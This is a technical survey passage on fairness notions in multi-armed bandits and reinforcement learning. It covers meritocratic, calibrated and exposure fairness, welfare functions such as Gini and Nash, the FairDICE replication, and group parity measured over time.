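Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, propose two conditions. Smooth fairness requires arms with similar reward distributions to have similar probabilities:

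D(πₜ(i), πₜ(j)) ≤ ε₁ D(rᵢ, rⱼ) + ε₂

Here D measures the difference between two distributions, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the strictness. Calibrated fairness requires the program to choose each arm with the probability that it would give the highest reward in that round. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 1 and 0.8, so meritocratic fairness lets the program choose the first arm every time. Calibrated fairness requires it to choose the first arm with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, because the second gives the higher reward in 40% of rounds. A program cannot meet this requirement exactly before it knows the distributions, so Liu and colleagues measure its total shortfall, called the fairness regret, and prove that it is at most on the order of (kT)^(2/3).

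Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object to winner-takes-all results on behalf of the people behind the arms. A music site that always promotes the album with the most clicks can put the makers of almost equally popular albums out of business. They give each arm a share of exposure in proportion to its merit:

π(a) = f(μₐ) / Σ f(μ_b)

where the sum runs over all arms b, and f is a function that the designer chooses to turn expected reward into merit. This choice does much of the work. For universities with success rates of 60% and 50%, f(μ) = μ gives a split of about 55/45, while f(μ) = μ¹⁰ gives 86/14. Wang and colleagues prove that fairness regret grows only as √(kT), ignoring logarithms, provided that merit never falls close to zero and f is not too steep. Without either restriction, it can grow in proportion to T.

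Learning these shares is harder when the program receives only a team's total result. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) defines an arm's merit as what it adds, on average, to the teams it could join. The paper proves that fairness regret in this setting must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and gives an algorithm that matches that rate up to logarithmic factors.

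Minimum selection rates ignore merit and guarantee every arm a share. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, require that after every round t,

⌊rᵢ t⌋ − Nᵢ(t) ≤ α

where rᵢ is the guaranteed share of arm i, Nᵢ(t) is the number of times the program has chosen it, and α is the tolerance. They measure regret against the best policy that respects the shares, and by that measure the regret of their algorithm eventually stops growing, because the guaranteed choices supply all the exploration it needs. The ordinary cost remains. A 25% share for an arm that is worse by 0.1 loses 0.025 per round for ever.

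Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested minimum rates on people by pairing online participants in a game of Tetris. An algorithm decided who would place the next seven pieces and guaranteed each player 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. Among 282 participants, the weaker players trusted the system significantly more at 33% than at 25%. The researchers found no decrease in scores with fairer splits, though they had expected one.

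*Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines these rules by guaranteeing each group a minimum share and dividing that share within the group according to merit.

Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, use the rule of Dwork and colleagues that similar people should have similar chances. They assume that nobody can write down the distance between people, but that a regulator can recognize unfairness when they see it. After each round, the regulator flags every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance allows, but doesn't report by how much. Over T rounds, for a broad class of distances, the number of significant violations their algorithm commits grows only with the logarithm of T, and its regret against the best fair policy grows as √T. The guarantee assumes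 that the regulator checks every pair accurately in every round, which is a heavy workload.

The table applies each notion to the two universities once the firm knows that their success rates are 60% and 50%.

| Notion | Permitted splits, better / worse university | Highest success rate permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic | 50/50 to 100/0 | 60% |
| Smooth, with ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0 | 40/60 to 60/40 | 56% |
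| Calibrated | 55/45 | 55.5% |
| Exposure in proportion to success rate | 54.5/45.5 | 55.5% |
| Minimum rate of 25% | 25/75 to 75/25 | 57.5% |
| Similarity, with a distance of 0.3 | 35/65 to 65/35 | 56.5% |

Meritocratic fairness is the only one of these notions that does not reduce reward once learning is over. The others permanently give up some reward to spread opportunities more widely. Regret measured against the best fair policy does not include this loss, so it can be low even when the loss is large.

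### Is expected reward the same as merit?

Meritocratic fairness defines merit as expected reward to the decision-maker. A regulator therefore does not have to design a measure of how similar people are, but fairness then depends on what the decision-maker wants and how it measures success.

Suppose managers' ratings understate women's performance by 0.1. A woman whose true quality is 0.65 then has an expected rating of 0.55, while a man of quality 0.60 has an expected rating of 0.60. Under merit-based fairness, a program that learns from these ratings may hire the man every time and must never favour the woman. More data only increases its confidence in the wrong ranking. In their paper on infinite and contextual bandits, Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes an accurate measure of quality and is not guaranteed to correct biased data or past inequities.

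Deliberate manipulation can have a similar effect. Zhang and Wang show that an attacker who falsifies a small amount of reward data can cause unfair decisions in a constant fraction of rounds without changing the rate at which regret grows. Favouring one of two nearly equal sellers costs a platform almost nothing, so a platform that monitors only its revenue could miss the attack. Zhang and Wang also give algorithms that stay fair if the designer knows roughly how much manipulation to expect.

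Even an accurate measure of performance may be the wrong basis for fairness. Gillen and colleagues give the example of college admissions that favour a group because of historical discrimination against it, even if its members' expected performance is lower. Meritocratic fairness forbids such a policy.

In an MDP, merit also depends on factors unrelated to the applicant. The discount factor can reverse the order of the Q*-values, as it did for the firm with one vacancy, so the same person could have a claim to the job at an impatient firm but not at a patient one. A firm that sees applicants one at a time chooses only between "hire" and "reject", so the condition does not cover comparisons between people who apply in different months. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a condition that applies across time would be practical.

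Two further objections are that the condition permits too much. Liu and colleagues point out that a group that is only slightly better on average can take every place, even though many of its members are worse than many of the people they displace. This objection is weaker when the program has enough information about each individual to determine their quality. Jabbari and colleagues themselves describe "conditional discrimination", in which a program picks group A whenever A's candidate is better and tosses a coin whenever B's candidate is better. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the places and the program still meets the condition.

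Jabbari and colleagues reply that they intend the condition as necessary for fairness, not sufficient. This makes their impossibility results stronger, since any stricter definition inherits them. They argue that the condition should apply at every step because learning can take a long time and the people affected in the meantime matter too. An exemption for 1% of decisions could also let a program mistreat a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

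The reply answers the objections about tiny advantages and conditional discrimination, because a designer can add further conditions, but it leaves the objection about past injustice unanswered. If fairness sometimes requires favouring a candidate with a lower expected reward, then meritocratic fairness is not even necessary for fairness. Calibrated fairness can also conflict with meritocratic fairness. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1.2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second arm has the lower average reward, 0.72, but calibrated fairness requires the program to choose it 60% of the time.

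Joseph and colleagues note that the k³ lower bound for bandits still holds if a designer drops the ban on favouring worse options and requires only that arms with exactly equal expected rewards be chosen with equal probability.

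## Fairness between users through a welfare function

Meritocratic fairness compares options by a single reward, usually the decision-maker's. Many programs serve several users, each with their own reward, so the choice of policy also determines which users gain. Suppose the firm that recruits for two departments now has three possible policies, with returns of (10, 2), (5, 5) and (7, 4). Which one it should choose depends on its welfare function, which combines the two departments' returns into a single score. Welfare functions can also compare the returns of several learning agents, or how well a language model serves different groups of annotators.

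### Three conditions for a fair welfare function

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair solution to satisfy three conditions:

- Efficiency. If a policy gives at least one user more and nobody less, it has higher welfare. Without this condition, giving everyone nothing could count as perfectly fair.
- Impartiality. Swapping the users makes no difference, so (10, 2) and (2, 10) have the same welfare.
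- Equity, in the form of the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. Moving some return from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises welfare, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

Write W for the welfare function. For two users with v₁ > v₂, the transfer principle requires that

W(v₁ − ε, v₂ + ε) > W(v₁, v₂) whenever 0 < ε < v₁ − v₂

So (9, 3) is better than (10, 2). The principle does not rank (7, 4) against (10, 2), because moving from (10, 2) to (7, 4) takes 3 from the first department and gives the second only 2. Welfare functions differ in how much loss in the total they allow for a more equal split.

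### From the sum to the minimum

The utilitarian function is the sum of the returns, and the max-min or egalitarian function is the smallest return. The Nash product multiplies the returns together, which ranks policies in the same order as adding their logarithms. Two larger families cover the ground in between. The first, α-fairness, comes from computer networking and adds up u(v) over all users, where

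u(v) = v^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and u(v) = log v if α = 1

α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives the Nash product, and very large values of α approach the minimum. An extra unit of return to a user who already has v is weighted by v^(−α). With α = 1, a unit for a department that has 2 counts five times as much as a unit for one that has 10, and with α = 2 it counts 25 times as much.

The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from smallest to largest and then takes a weighted sum:

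W(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the smallest return, and the weights add up to 1. A user's weight depends only on their rank. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, an extra unit for the worse-off department counts three times as much as one for the other, however large the gap between them.

| Welfare function | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | (7, 4) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
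| Sum | 12 | 10 | 11 | (10, 2) |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | 4 | (5, 5) |
| Nash product | 20 | 25 | 28 | (7, 4) |
| α-fairness, α = 3 | −0.1300 | −0.0400 | −0.0415 | (5, 5) |
| Gini, weights 0.65 and 0.35 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 5.05 | (7, 4) |
| Gini, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 | (5, 5) |

The best policy depends on the Gini weights. It is (10, 2) if the weight on the worse-off department is below 0.6, (7, 4) if that weight is between 0.6 and two thirds, and (5, 5) if it is higher.

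The sum fails the equity condition because a transfer between users leaves it unchanged. The minimum fails the efficiency condition because it is 5 for both (5, 5) and (9, 5). The Gini function satisfies all three conditions. The Nash product and α-fairness with α above 0 also satisfy them when all returns are positive.

Three conditions therefore leave many welfare functions to choose from. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2022) propose four axioms and prove that only Nash welfare satisfies all of them, which rules out the minimum and the Gini function. Choosing Nash welfare on this basis means accepting all four axioms, and people can reasonably reject one.

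The Nash product ranks policies the same way whatever units each user's reward is measured in. Suppose the second department changes its scoring system so that its returns triple, and the three policies now give (10, 6), (5, 15) and (7, 12). Every product triples, so (7, 12) still scores highest. But the policy with the highest sum changes from the first to the second, and the one with the highest minimum changes from the second to the third. Independence from units is useful if the rewards are arbitrary scores, but a drawback if they are comparable amounts, such as days of waiting, because the product then does not reflect how much each user has at stake. The product also cannot rank the policies when one user's return is zero under all of them, since every policy then scores zero.

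### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose the firm tosses a coin and gives its departments (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each department can expect 5, so the minimum of the expected returns is 5. But the minimum is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected minimum is 0. The first calculation gives the welfare of expected returns, W(E[v]), and the second gives expected welfare, E[W(v)]. For a concave function, which includes every function in the table except the raw product, expected welfare can never be the higher of the two. (The sum of logarithms is the concave form of the product.)

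The right measure depends on what a run represents. If a run is one day and the firm tosses the coin every morning, the departments will receive similar amounts over a year, but if a run is a ten-year budget, one department gets nothing for a decade. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. The ten-year budget is a counterexample because it gets a perfect score on that measure.

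### Why the Bellman equation fails

The equation for Q* given earlier, known as the Bellman equation, assumes that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the program got there, but with a non-linear welfare function it can. Suppose the firm wants to maximise the smaller return, ignores discounting, and has a final choice between plans worth (4, 4) and (2, 7). If neither department has received anything yet, the firm should choose (4, 4). If the first department has already received 5, the totals would be (9, 4) and (7, 7), so the firm should choose (2, 7). The state therefore has no single best action and no single Q*.

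Siddique and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the best plan from the start is no longer the best when judged from a later state. They prove that this problem does not arise if the program maximises long-run average reward in an environment where it can always get back to any state that matters, because early rewards then have no effect on the average.

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use tiny problems to show other failures. In the simplest, one arm gives two users rewards of (1, 0), the other gives (0, 1), and the aim is to maximise the smaller expected return. The best fixed policy is to choose each arm half the time. Policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves a policy using its current values, never finds this policy if γ is 0.5 or more. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always chooses the first arm gives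 returns of (10, 0). The method evaluates the next action as if this policy will be followed afterwards, which would give the first user another 9. Serving the second user now therefore gives (9, 1), which has a higher minimum than (10, 0). But the method then applies that choice to every round, which gives (0, 10), and the next iteration switches back.

In another of the paper's examples, the first user gets a head start before the same two arms become available. If the head start is 3 and γ is 0.9, the best policy chooses the first user's arm a third of the time, which gives both users an expected return of 6. If the second user has the head start, the best policy chooses the first user's arm two thirds of the time. An observer who sees the policy choose the first user's arm once cannot tell whether that choice was fair, because fairness depends on the policy's probabilities and on which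 user had the head start.

If we add a third arm worth 2/3 to each user, the best policy becomes always choosing that arm, even though neither user would choose it for themselves. Letting the users take turns to explore could therefore leave the best arm almost untested.

### How programs maximise welfare instead

One solution is to work with how often a policy takes each action instead of how good each action is. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. User i's expected return is then

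Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The frequencies must also be consistent with the transition probabilities:

Σ d(s, a) = p(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a′, s) d(s′, a′)

The first sum runs over the actions in s, the second over all states s′ and actions a′, and p(s) is the probability of starting in s. Every Jᵢ is linear in d, so maximising a concave W(J₁, …, Jₙ) is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. In each state, the program then takes each action in proportion to its frequency. Cousins and colleagues prove that planning this way takes polynomial time when the rewards and transitions are known. Mridul Agarwal, Vaneet Aggarwal and Tian Lan used a similar formulation.

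*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-step example with two actions worth (1, 4) and (3, 1). If p is the probability of the first action, the Nash product is (3 − 2p)(1 + 3p). It is highest at p = 7/12, where the expected returns are about (1.83, 2.75). A fixed weighted sum cannot replace this calculation. The matching weights are the reciprocals of the two returns, about 0.545 and 0.364, and they give both actions a weighted sum of exactly 2. Every policy therefore maximises the weighted sum, including those that always choose the same action.

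When the problem is too large to list every state, a program can use a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps. Let θ stand for those parameters. By the chain rule,

∇W(J(θ)) = Σ (∂W/∂Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ(θ)

At each step, the program estimates each user's expected return Jᵢ, gives more weight to users who are doing badly, and makes an ordinary update. For the sum of logarithms, each user's weight is 1/Jᵢ. For the Gini function, it is the weight assigned to the user's current rank. In 2021, Jingdi Chen, Yimeng Wang and Tian Lan applied α-fairness to actor-critic methods, a type of policy gradient, for network problems.

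In 2020, Siddique and colleagues added the Gini function to two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, and to DQN, which learns Q-values. Their version of DQN learns a separate Q-value for each user and picks the action whose Q-values have the highest Gini score. This maximises expected welfare, which is only a lower bound on their actual objective, the welfare of expected returns. The policy-gradient versions optimise that objective directly and can learn randomised policies.

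They tested the algorithms in three simulations: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and dividing bandwidth among 16 computers. Each Gini weight was half the one before it. With two users, the weights are two thirds and one third, so (5, 5) and (7, 4) score the same. With 16, the worst-off computer counts 32,768 times as much as the best-off one. The Gini versions had higher Gini scores and more even returns than the original algorithms over 50 runs of each of the first two simulations and 20 of the third. DQN did well in the sea otter and abalone simulation, but PPO had the best Gini score in the traffic light simulation.

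Cousins and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee on how long fair learning takes, which these experiments do not. Their algorithm, E⁴, either explores or announces a policy at each step. It explores a state until it has tried every action there often enough. Once it is unlikely to reach an unexplored state from its current one, it computes a policy from its estimates and announces it. With high probability, every announced policy is close to the best in welfare. The number of exploratory actions is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1−γ), and grows only logarithmically with the number of users.

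E⁴ avoids the exponential learning time of Fair-E³ by placing no fairness condition on exploration. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that exploration could harm some groups more than others and recommend monitoring it.

The E⁴ guarantee also requires that a small change in anyone's return never cause a disproportionate change in welfare. The Gini function and the minimum meet this requirement, but the geometric mean, a form of the Nash product, does not. With two users, if one has a return of 100, raising the other's from 0 to 0.01 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 1. Mandal and Gan also prove that the lowest achievable regret for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of users. Some of this growth is expected if welfare is the raw product, since doubling the returns of ten users multiplies the product by 1,024. Even so, Nash welfare, which their axioms favour, is the hardest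 of these functions to learn with a guarantee.

### FairDICE and its replication

FairDICE is designed for offline learning, where a program has only old records to learn from. It maximises

Σ u(Jᵢ) − β D(d, d_data)

where u is the α-fairness function, D measures how far the policy's frequencies are from those in the records, and β sets how closely the policy must follow the records. FairDICE learns one weight per user, which is higher for users with lower returns, and uses the weights to decide which recorded actions to imitate more often.

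Kim and colleagues first tested FairDICE in a simulated building with four rooms and three goals, using 300 recorded runs of a program that moved at random. They measured evenness with Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal. Maximising the sum gave a total return of 0.086 and an index of 0.50, because the resulting program favoured the nearest goal. Maximising Nash welfare gave a total of 0.082 and an index of 0.996. They also reported that FairDICE matched or beat existing methods on simulated robots and performed consistently across a wide range of β. The "users" in the robot tests were objectives such as speed and saving energy, so these tests measure balance between objectives, not the treatment of people.

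Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that a programming error had invalidated the robot results. For each batch of 256 recorded actions, the code should have multiplied each action's weight by the logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to that action. Because two arrays had mismatched shapes, it multiplied every weight by every logarithm, making 65,536 products. Adding these up gave every action the same influence, so the fairness weights cancelled out. The program was just imitating the recorded actions, which also explains why changing β made no difference. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error in February 2026 but had not released a correction by early May.

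With the error fixed, performance depended heavily on β, and most values gave worse results than plain imitation. Adema and colleagues chose the best β for each dataset using five training runs and tested it on five others. FairDICE then did about as well as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on the one for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. But choosing β this way required testing policies in the simulator, which a firm with only old records cannot do.

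The four-room experiment did not contain the error, and once Adema and colleagues had the original code, they reproduced its results exactly. They also tested unbalanced records, in which 80% of visits were to one goal. FairDICE was still fairer than a program that maximised the sum, but its Jain's index peaked at 0.7–0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced records.

The FairDICE test most relevant to society has 100 people who belong to five overlapping groups. At each step the program chooses one of seven ways to divide a benefit, and groups that have received more tend to get better options later. FairDICE came close to a hand-written fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when it learned from decisions that had always favoured one group. The method is therefore least reliable for firms with a history of discrimination, which would need it most, because their personnel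 files are more like the one-sided decisions than the random ones.

### Changing a policy after training

A developer may want to change the balance between users once a program is in service. In their 2026 work on trained policies, Siddique and colleagues leave the original policy π untouched and train a second network, QFair, to estimate how each action will affect welfare. QFair takes into account g, the list of what each user has received so far, so the same state can call for different actions. The reward for a step is the change in welfare, W(g + r) − W(g), where r is the list of new rewards. Over a run, these changes add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare, which makes ordinary Q-learning possible again. The adjusted policy is

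π′(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s) exp(λ Q(s, g, a))

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment.

The paper sets out to maximise the welfare of expected returns, but averaging these step rewards gives expected welfare. The theory wrongly treats the two as equivalent. They are equal if nothing in the run is random, but they differ by 5 in the coin-toss example. The method also needs a separate reward for each user while the program is in use. Each QFair network learns one welfare function, so a new function requires a new network, though the developer can reuse the recorded runs.

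In the otter and abalone simulation, the adjusted policies produced more even populations than any other method tested, including training on the Gini function from the start. A harder test has four crops that regrow at different speeds. Each cell in the table gives the average total reward, then the reward from the worst-served crop.

| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Adjusted with QFair | Trained on the Gini function |
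|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 804 / 0.03 | 483 / 52 |
| A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 695 / 0.02 | 614 / 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 639 / 0.22 | 619 / 0.05 |

The adjustment raised the total each time but barely helped the worst-served crop. PPO still got 90% of its reward from one crop. If the original policy almost never visits a crop, multiplying that tiny probability may not be enough. Training on the Gini function did much better with PPO but not with A2C, so a fair objective does not guarantee a fair result either.

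In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train a single network on many sets of Gini weights, so that whoever deploys it can choose the weights later. This avoids a separate training run for each set, but the developer has to plan for it before training.

### Does fairness always cost performance?

The firm that hires all 16 suitable applicants is a counterexample to Reuel and Ma's claim that any fair solution performs worse. In practice, a fairness method can even achieve a higher total than the algorithm it modifies, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. In the crop simulation, five of the six fairness methods did so on average. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the gain of 14 for A2C trained on the Gini function is small compared with the variation between runs. But the adjusted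 PPO gained about 15%, which shows that ordinary training had missed a better policy.

Offline learning may be another reason. Kim and colleagues found that fairer objectives kept total returns high across a wide range of β in randomly generated problems. They suggest that such objectives reduce the incentive to seek very high returns, which keeps the policy closer to situations that the records cover. Adema and colleagues found in their replication that fairer objectives improved both total returns and evenness when β was high, but the researchers are unsure why.

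Optimizing for fairness also worsened the total in some experiments. PPO trained on the Gini function lost 31% of its total in the crop simulation, while FairDICE lost only about 5% in the four rooms. In the 2020 otter and traffic simulations, the standard algorithms had better totals than their Gini versions, although the paper describes the loss as limited for traffic.

The claim also depends on measuring performance by the total return, which is itself a welfare function. Moving from (10, 2) to (7, 4) lowers the firm's total by 8% and doubles the return of the worse-off department. If the three policies are ranked by the return of the worse-off department instead, the one with the highest total is the worst.

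### Who chooses the function

Cousins and colleagues argue that algorithm designers should not decide what fairness means. They would leave the choice of welfare function to society, governments and the people affected, among others, and E⁴ accepts a new function at every step in case views change. To help with the choice, they offer a thought experiment in which someone designs a society and then has to live in it. This person should maximise the average return if chance decides their place, but the minimum return if an opponent assigns them the worst place.

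Impartiality is also a choice. In the 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues achieve it by assuming that all users count equally. That assumption is doubtful if one "user" is a group of 1,000 people and another is a group of ten, or if one group is owed compensation for past discrimination. The weighted sum of logarithms that Reuel and Ma describe for recommendations avoids the assumption, but somebody then has to justify each group's weight.

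When users share one policy, letting them set the weights after training does not resolve their disagreement about which policy to use, because each would prefer the weights that give them the higher return. The firm's first department would want a Gini weight below 0.6 on the worse-off department, since the first department then gets a return of 10. The second would want a weight above two thirds, since it then gets 5 instead of 2 or 4.

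## Fairness between groups and the period over which it is measured

Demographic parity and equal opportunity compare two groups by the share of each that gets a good decision. In an MDP the decisions may run over years, so a designer must also choose what to add up and over what period. That choice can change whether the decisions count as fair. A firm can hire the same share of each group every year and still, over two years, hire a share of one group that is ten times the other's.

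### Returns, outcomes and rates

Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, compare whole returns. They give each group its own MDP. The groups share the same states, actions and discount factor, but they can start in different states, move between states with different probabilities and earn different rewards. If J₀ and J₁ are the two groups' expected returns, return parity with tolerance ε requires

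|J₀ − J₁| ≤ ε

For a recommender system whose reward is user satisfaction, this means that men and women should be about equally satisfied over the long run.

Sometimes no policy can achieve this. In a counterexample from Chi and colleagues, there are two states that nobody can leave, and only one gives a reward. If that reward is 1 per step, γ is 0.9 and each group starts in a different state, the gap in discounted return between the groups is 10 under any policy.

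Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, separate the decision-maker's reward from the individual's. A bank's reward is its profit. An applicant's reward, written ρ, is 1 if the bank offers a loan and 0 if it refuses. Demographic parity then requires

E[ρ | majority] = E[ρ | minority]

where each average covers the whole run and gives later steps less weight. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison between the qualified members of each group. A fair policy may not exist here either, but it always does if ρ depends only on the action, because the bank can hold a lottery that ignores everything it knows about the applicants.

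Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, use a ratio that they call the long-term benefit rate. At every step each group has a demand, such as the number of qualified applicants, and a supply, such as the number of them the firm hires. The rate for group g is

expected total supply to g / expected total demand from g

and the bias of a policy is the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The order of the two operations matters: this measure adds first and divides afterwards. The table shows a firm's decisions about qualified applicants.

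| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 80 of 100 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Year two | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Average of the yearly rates | 40% | 40% |
| Both years together | 80 of 110 (73%) | 8 of 110 (7%) |

The firm satisfies equal opportunity exactly in each year, so the average of the yearly rates shows no bias, but the benefit rate shows a bias of 65 percentage points. The average is misleading because it weights people differently depending on when they apply. Hiring one more member of B in year one would raise B's average by 5 points, while one more in year two would raise it by only half a point. Xu and colleagues call this unequal weighting temporal discrimination.

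Whether the firm was unfair depends on why it stopped hiring, which the benefit rate doesn't show. If a recession left it no money in year two, it treated everyone who applied at the same time alike, and the 65-point gap reflects bad luck in timing. If it knew that most of group B would apply in year two and spent its budget early, the gap is a good measure of how unfair it was.

Xu and colleagues say that the earlier definitions by Chi, Wen and their co-authors share this flaw because they average step-by-step rates. This is true of some uses, such as the policing reward Chi and colleagues suggest, which is a ratio for each period. Adding up such ratios does cause the problem. But the loan reward in Wen and colleagues' work counts the loans a person gets over time and never divides by the number of people who applied at that step. The benefit rate has a related weakness, because its formal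 definition discounts later supply and demand. A hire in year two therefore counts for less than one in year one unless γ is 1.

### Constraints and penalties

To enforce demographic parity, Wen and colleagues plan with the discounted action frequencies d(s, a), as in the method for welfare functions, and add one condition for each group z:

(1 / p_z) Σ d(s, a) ρ(s, a) = c

The sum covers the states of people in group z, p_z is that group's share of the population at the start, and c is the same for both groups. The problem is linear, so standard software finds the best fair policy in polynomial time. The method requires known transition probabilities, a finite set of states and fixed group membership.

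For larger problems, a search program draws a batch of candidate policies and estimates each one's reward and gap between groups from sample runs. If too few candidates meet the limit on the gap, it picks those with the smallest gaps. Otherwise, it picks those within the limit that have the highest rewards. It then draws the next batch closer to the ones it picked. The search may not find the best policy.

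Wen and colleagues tested the search on simulated loans, using American credit-score data and a limit of 0.10 on the gap in loan rates. In the simulation, a refusal can make an applicant less able to repay later.

| Bank's policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Fair if decisions changed nothing | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Fair given the effects of decisions | 10.40 | 0.10 |
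| Same chance for every applicant | 10.00 | 0 |

Leaving race out of the policy produced a gap of 42 percentage points, and meeting the fairness constraint reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3%. Most of the improvement came from having a constraint at all. Accounting for the effects of decisions narrowed the gap by another 4 points, but Wen and colleagues chose the size of those effects by hand, so a real bank might gain more or less from this step.

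The last policy in the table is fair however the applicants change, so a bank that does not yet know the transition probabilities can follow it while collecting data and then switch to a more profitable policy. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this plan stays within the tolerance throughout, provided the initial policy tries every action in every state often enough.

Xu and colleagues use a penalty instead of a constraint. Their program maximises

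return − α × bias²

where α sets the importance of fairness. The bias is a difference between ratios, not a sum of rewards, so ordinary policy-gradient methods cannot handle it directly. The quotient rule solves the problem. Writing S and D for a group's total supply and demand,

∇(S / D) = ∇S / D − S ∇D / D²

and both gradients on the right are of the ordinary kind. In a lending simulation, the method reduced the bias by 87.5% compared with a program that ignored fairness, to 0.02. In a simulated epidemic it had a bias of 0.01 and the same reward as the program that ignored fairness. In a third test, which divided 30 units of attention among five sites, it had both the lowest bias and the highest reward of the four methods compared.

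The quotient rule also shows the danger that a program can raise a group's rate by reducing the group's demand. If a firm hires 8 of B's 110 qualified applicants and 90 of the others give up applying, the rate rises from 7% to 40% with no additional hires. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rate does not account for the size of the demand, and suggest adding a term to the objective to control it.

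Chi and colleagues start from an upper limit on the gap in returns, made up of how much the groups' rewards differ, how differently the program treats the groups, and how much the states they visit differ. A designer cannot change the difference in rewards, so the method targets the difference in states. A separate network for each group turns a user's state into a list of features, and a shared policy uses these features to choose actions. From time to time, the program adjusts the better-off group's network to make the two groups' features more alike. In simulations built from film and book ratings, more frequent adjustments narrowed the gap between groups but lowered the overall return.

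### Each step, a window or the whole run

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two plans for sharing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. Under the first, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the next two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses after four months, but people in B wait longer under the first.

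Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fairness by when a process is judged. Long-term fairness depends only on the final totals. Periodic fairness depends on the totals at regular intervals, and anytime fairness on the totals after every step. Bounded fairness depends on the totals at checkpoints set by events, such as the delivery of each million doses. They also suggest adding up how far each party is from the average at every step. B is never behind the average under the second vaccine plan, but under the first it is behind by 10,000 doses after one month, 20,000 after two and 10,000 after three, or 40,000 dose-months in all.

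All of these checks use totals since the start. A step-wise check looks only at the latest decisions, and a windowed check looks at a fixed number of recent ones. Checks over different periods can require opposite decisions. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 10 qualified applicants a year, and a firm with 10 vacancies a year hired 8 people from A and 2 from B in the first year.

| Hires in year two | Rates in year two, A / B | Rates over both years, A / B |
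|---|---|---|
| 5 from A, 5 from B | 50% / 50% | 65% / 35% |
| 2 from A, 8 from B | 20% / 80% | 50% / 50% |

Equality over one year requires the first option and equality over two years requires the second, so no division of the ten vacancies achieves both. The firm has already broken any rule that also requires the running total to be equal after year one.

Compensating for an earlier imbalance is easier to defend when the same parties are involved each time. A country that got its vaccines late can get the next ones early. In hiring, balancing the totals for groups A and B over two years does not balance outcomes for their individual members, because the members of B who gain in year two are mostly not the people the firm rejected in year one, and the members of A who lose out did not benefit from the earlier imbalance.

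### Why fairness over time needs memory

The firm can choose the second option only if it knows what happened in year one. Alamdari and colleagues therefore call this kind of fairness non-Markovian, and restore the Markov property by adding memory to the state.

The memory needed can be small: to take turns giving doughnuts to two children, a program needs to remember only who got the last one. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how well each party is doing has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many states could compute it from the history. Running totals that can grow forever do not meet this condition, but a fixed run length limits how large they can get.

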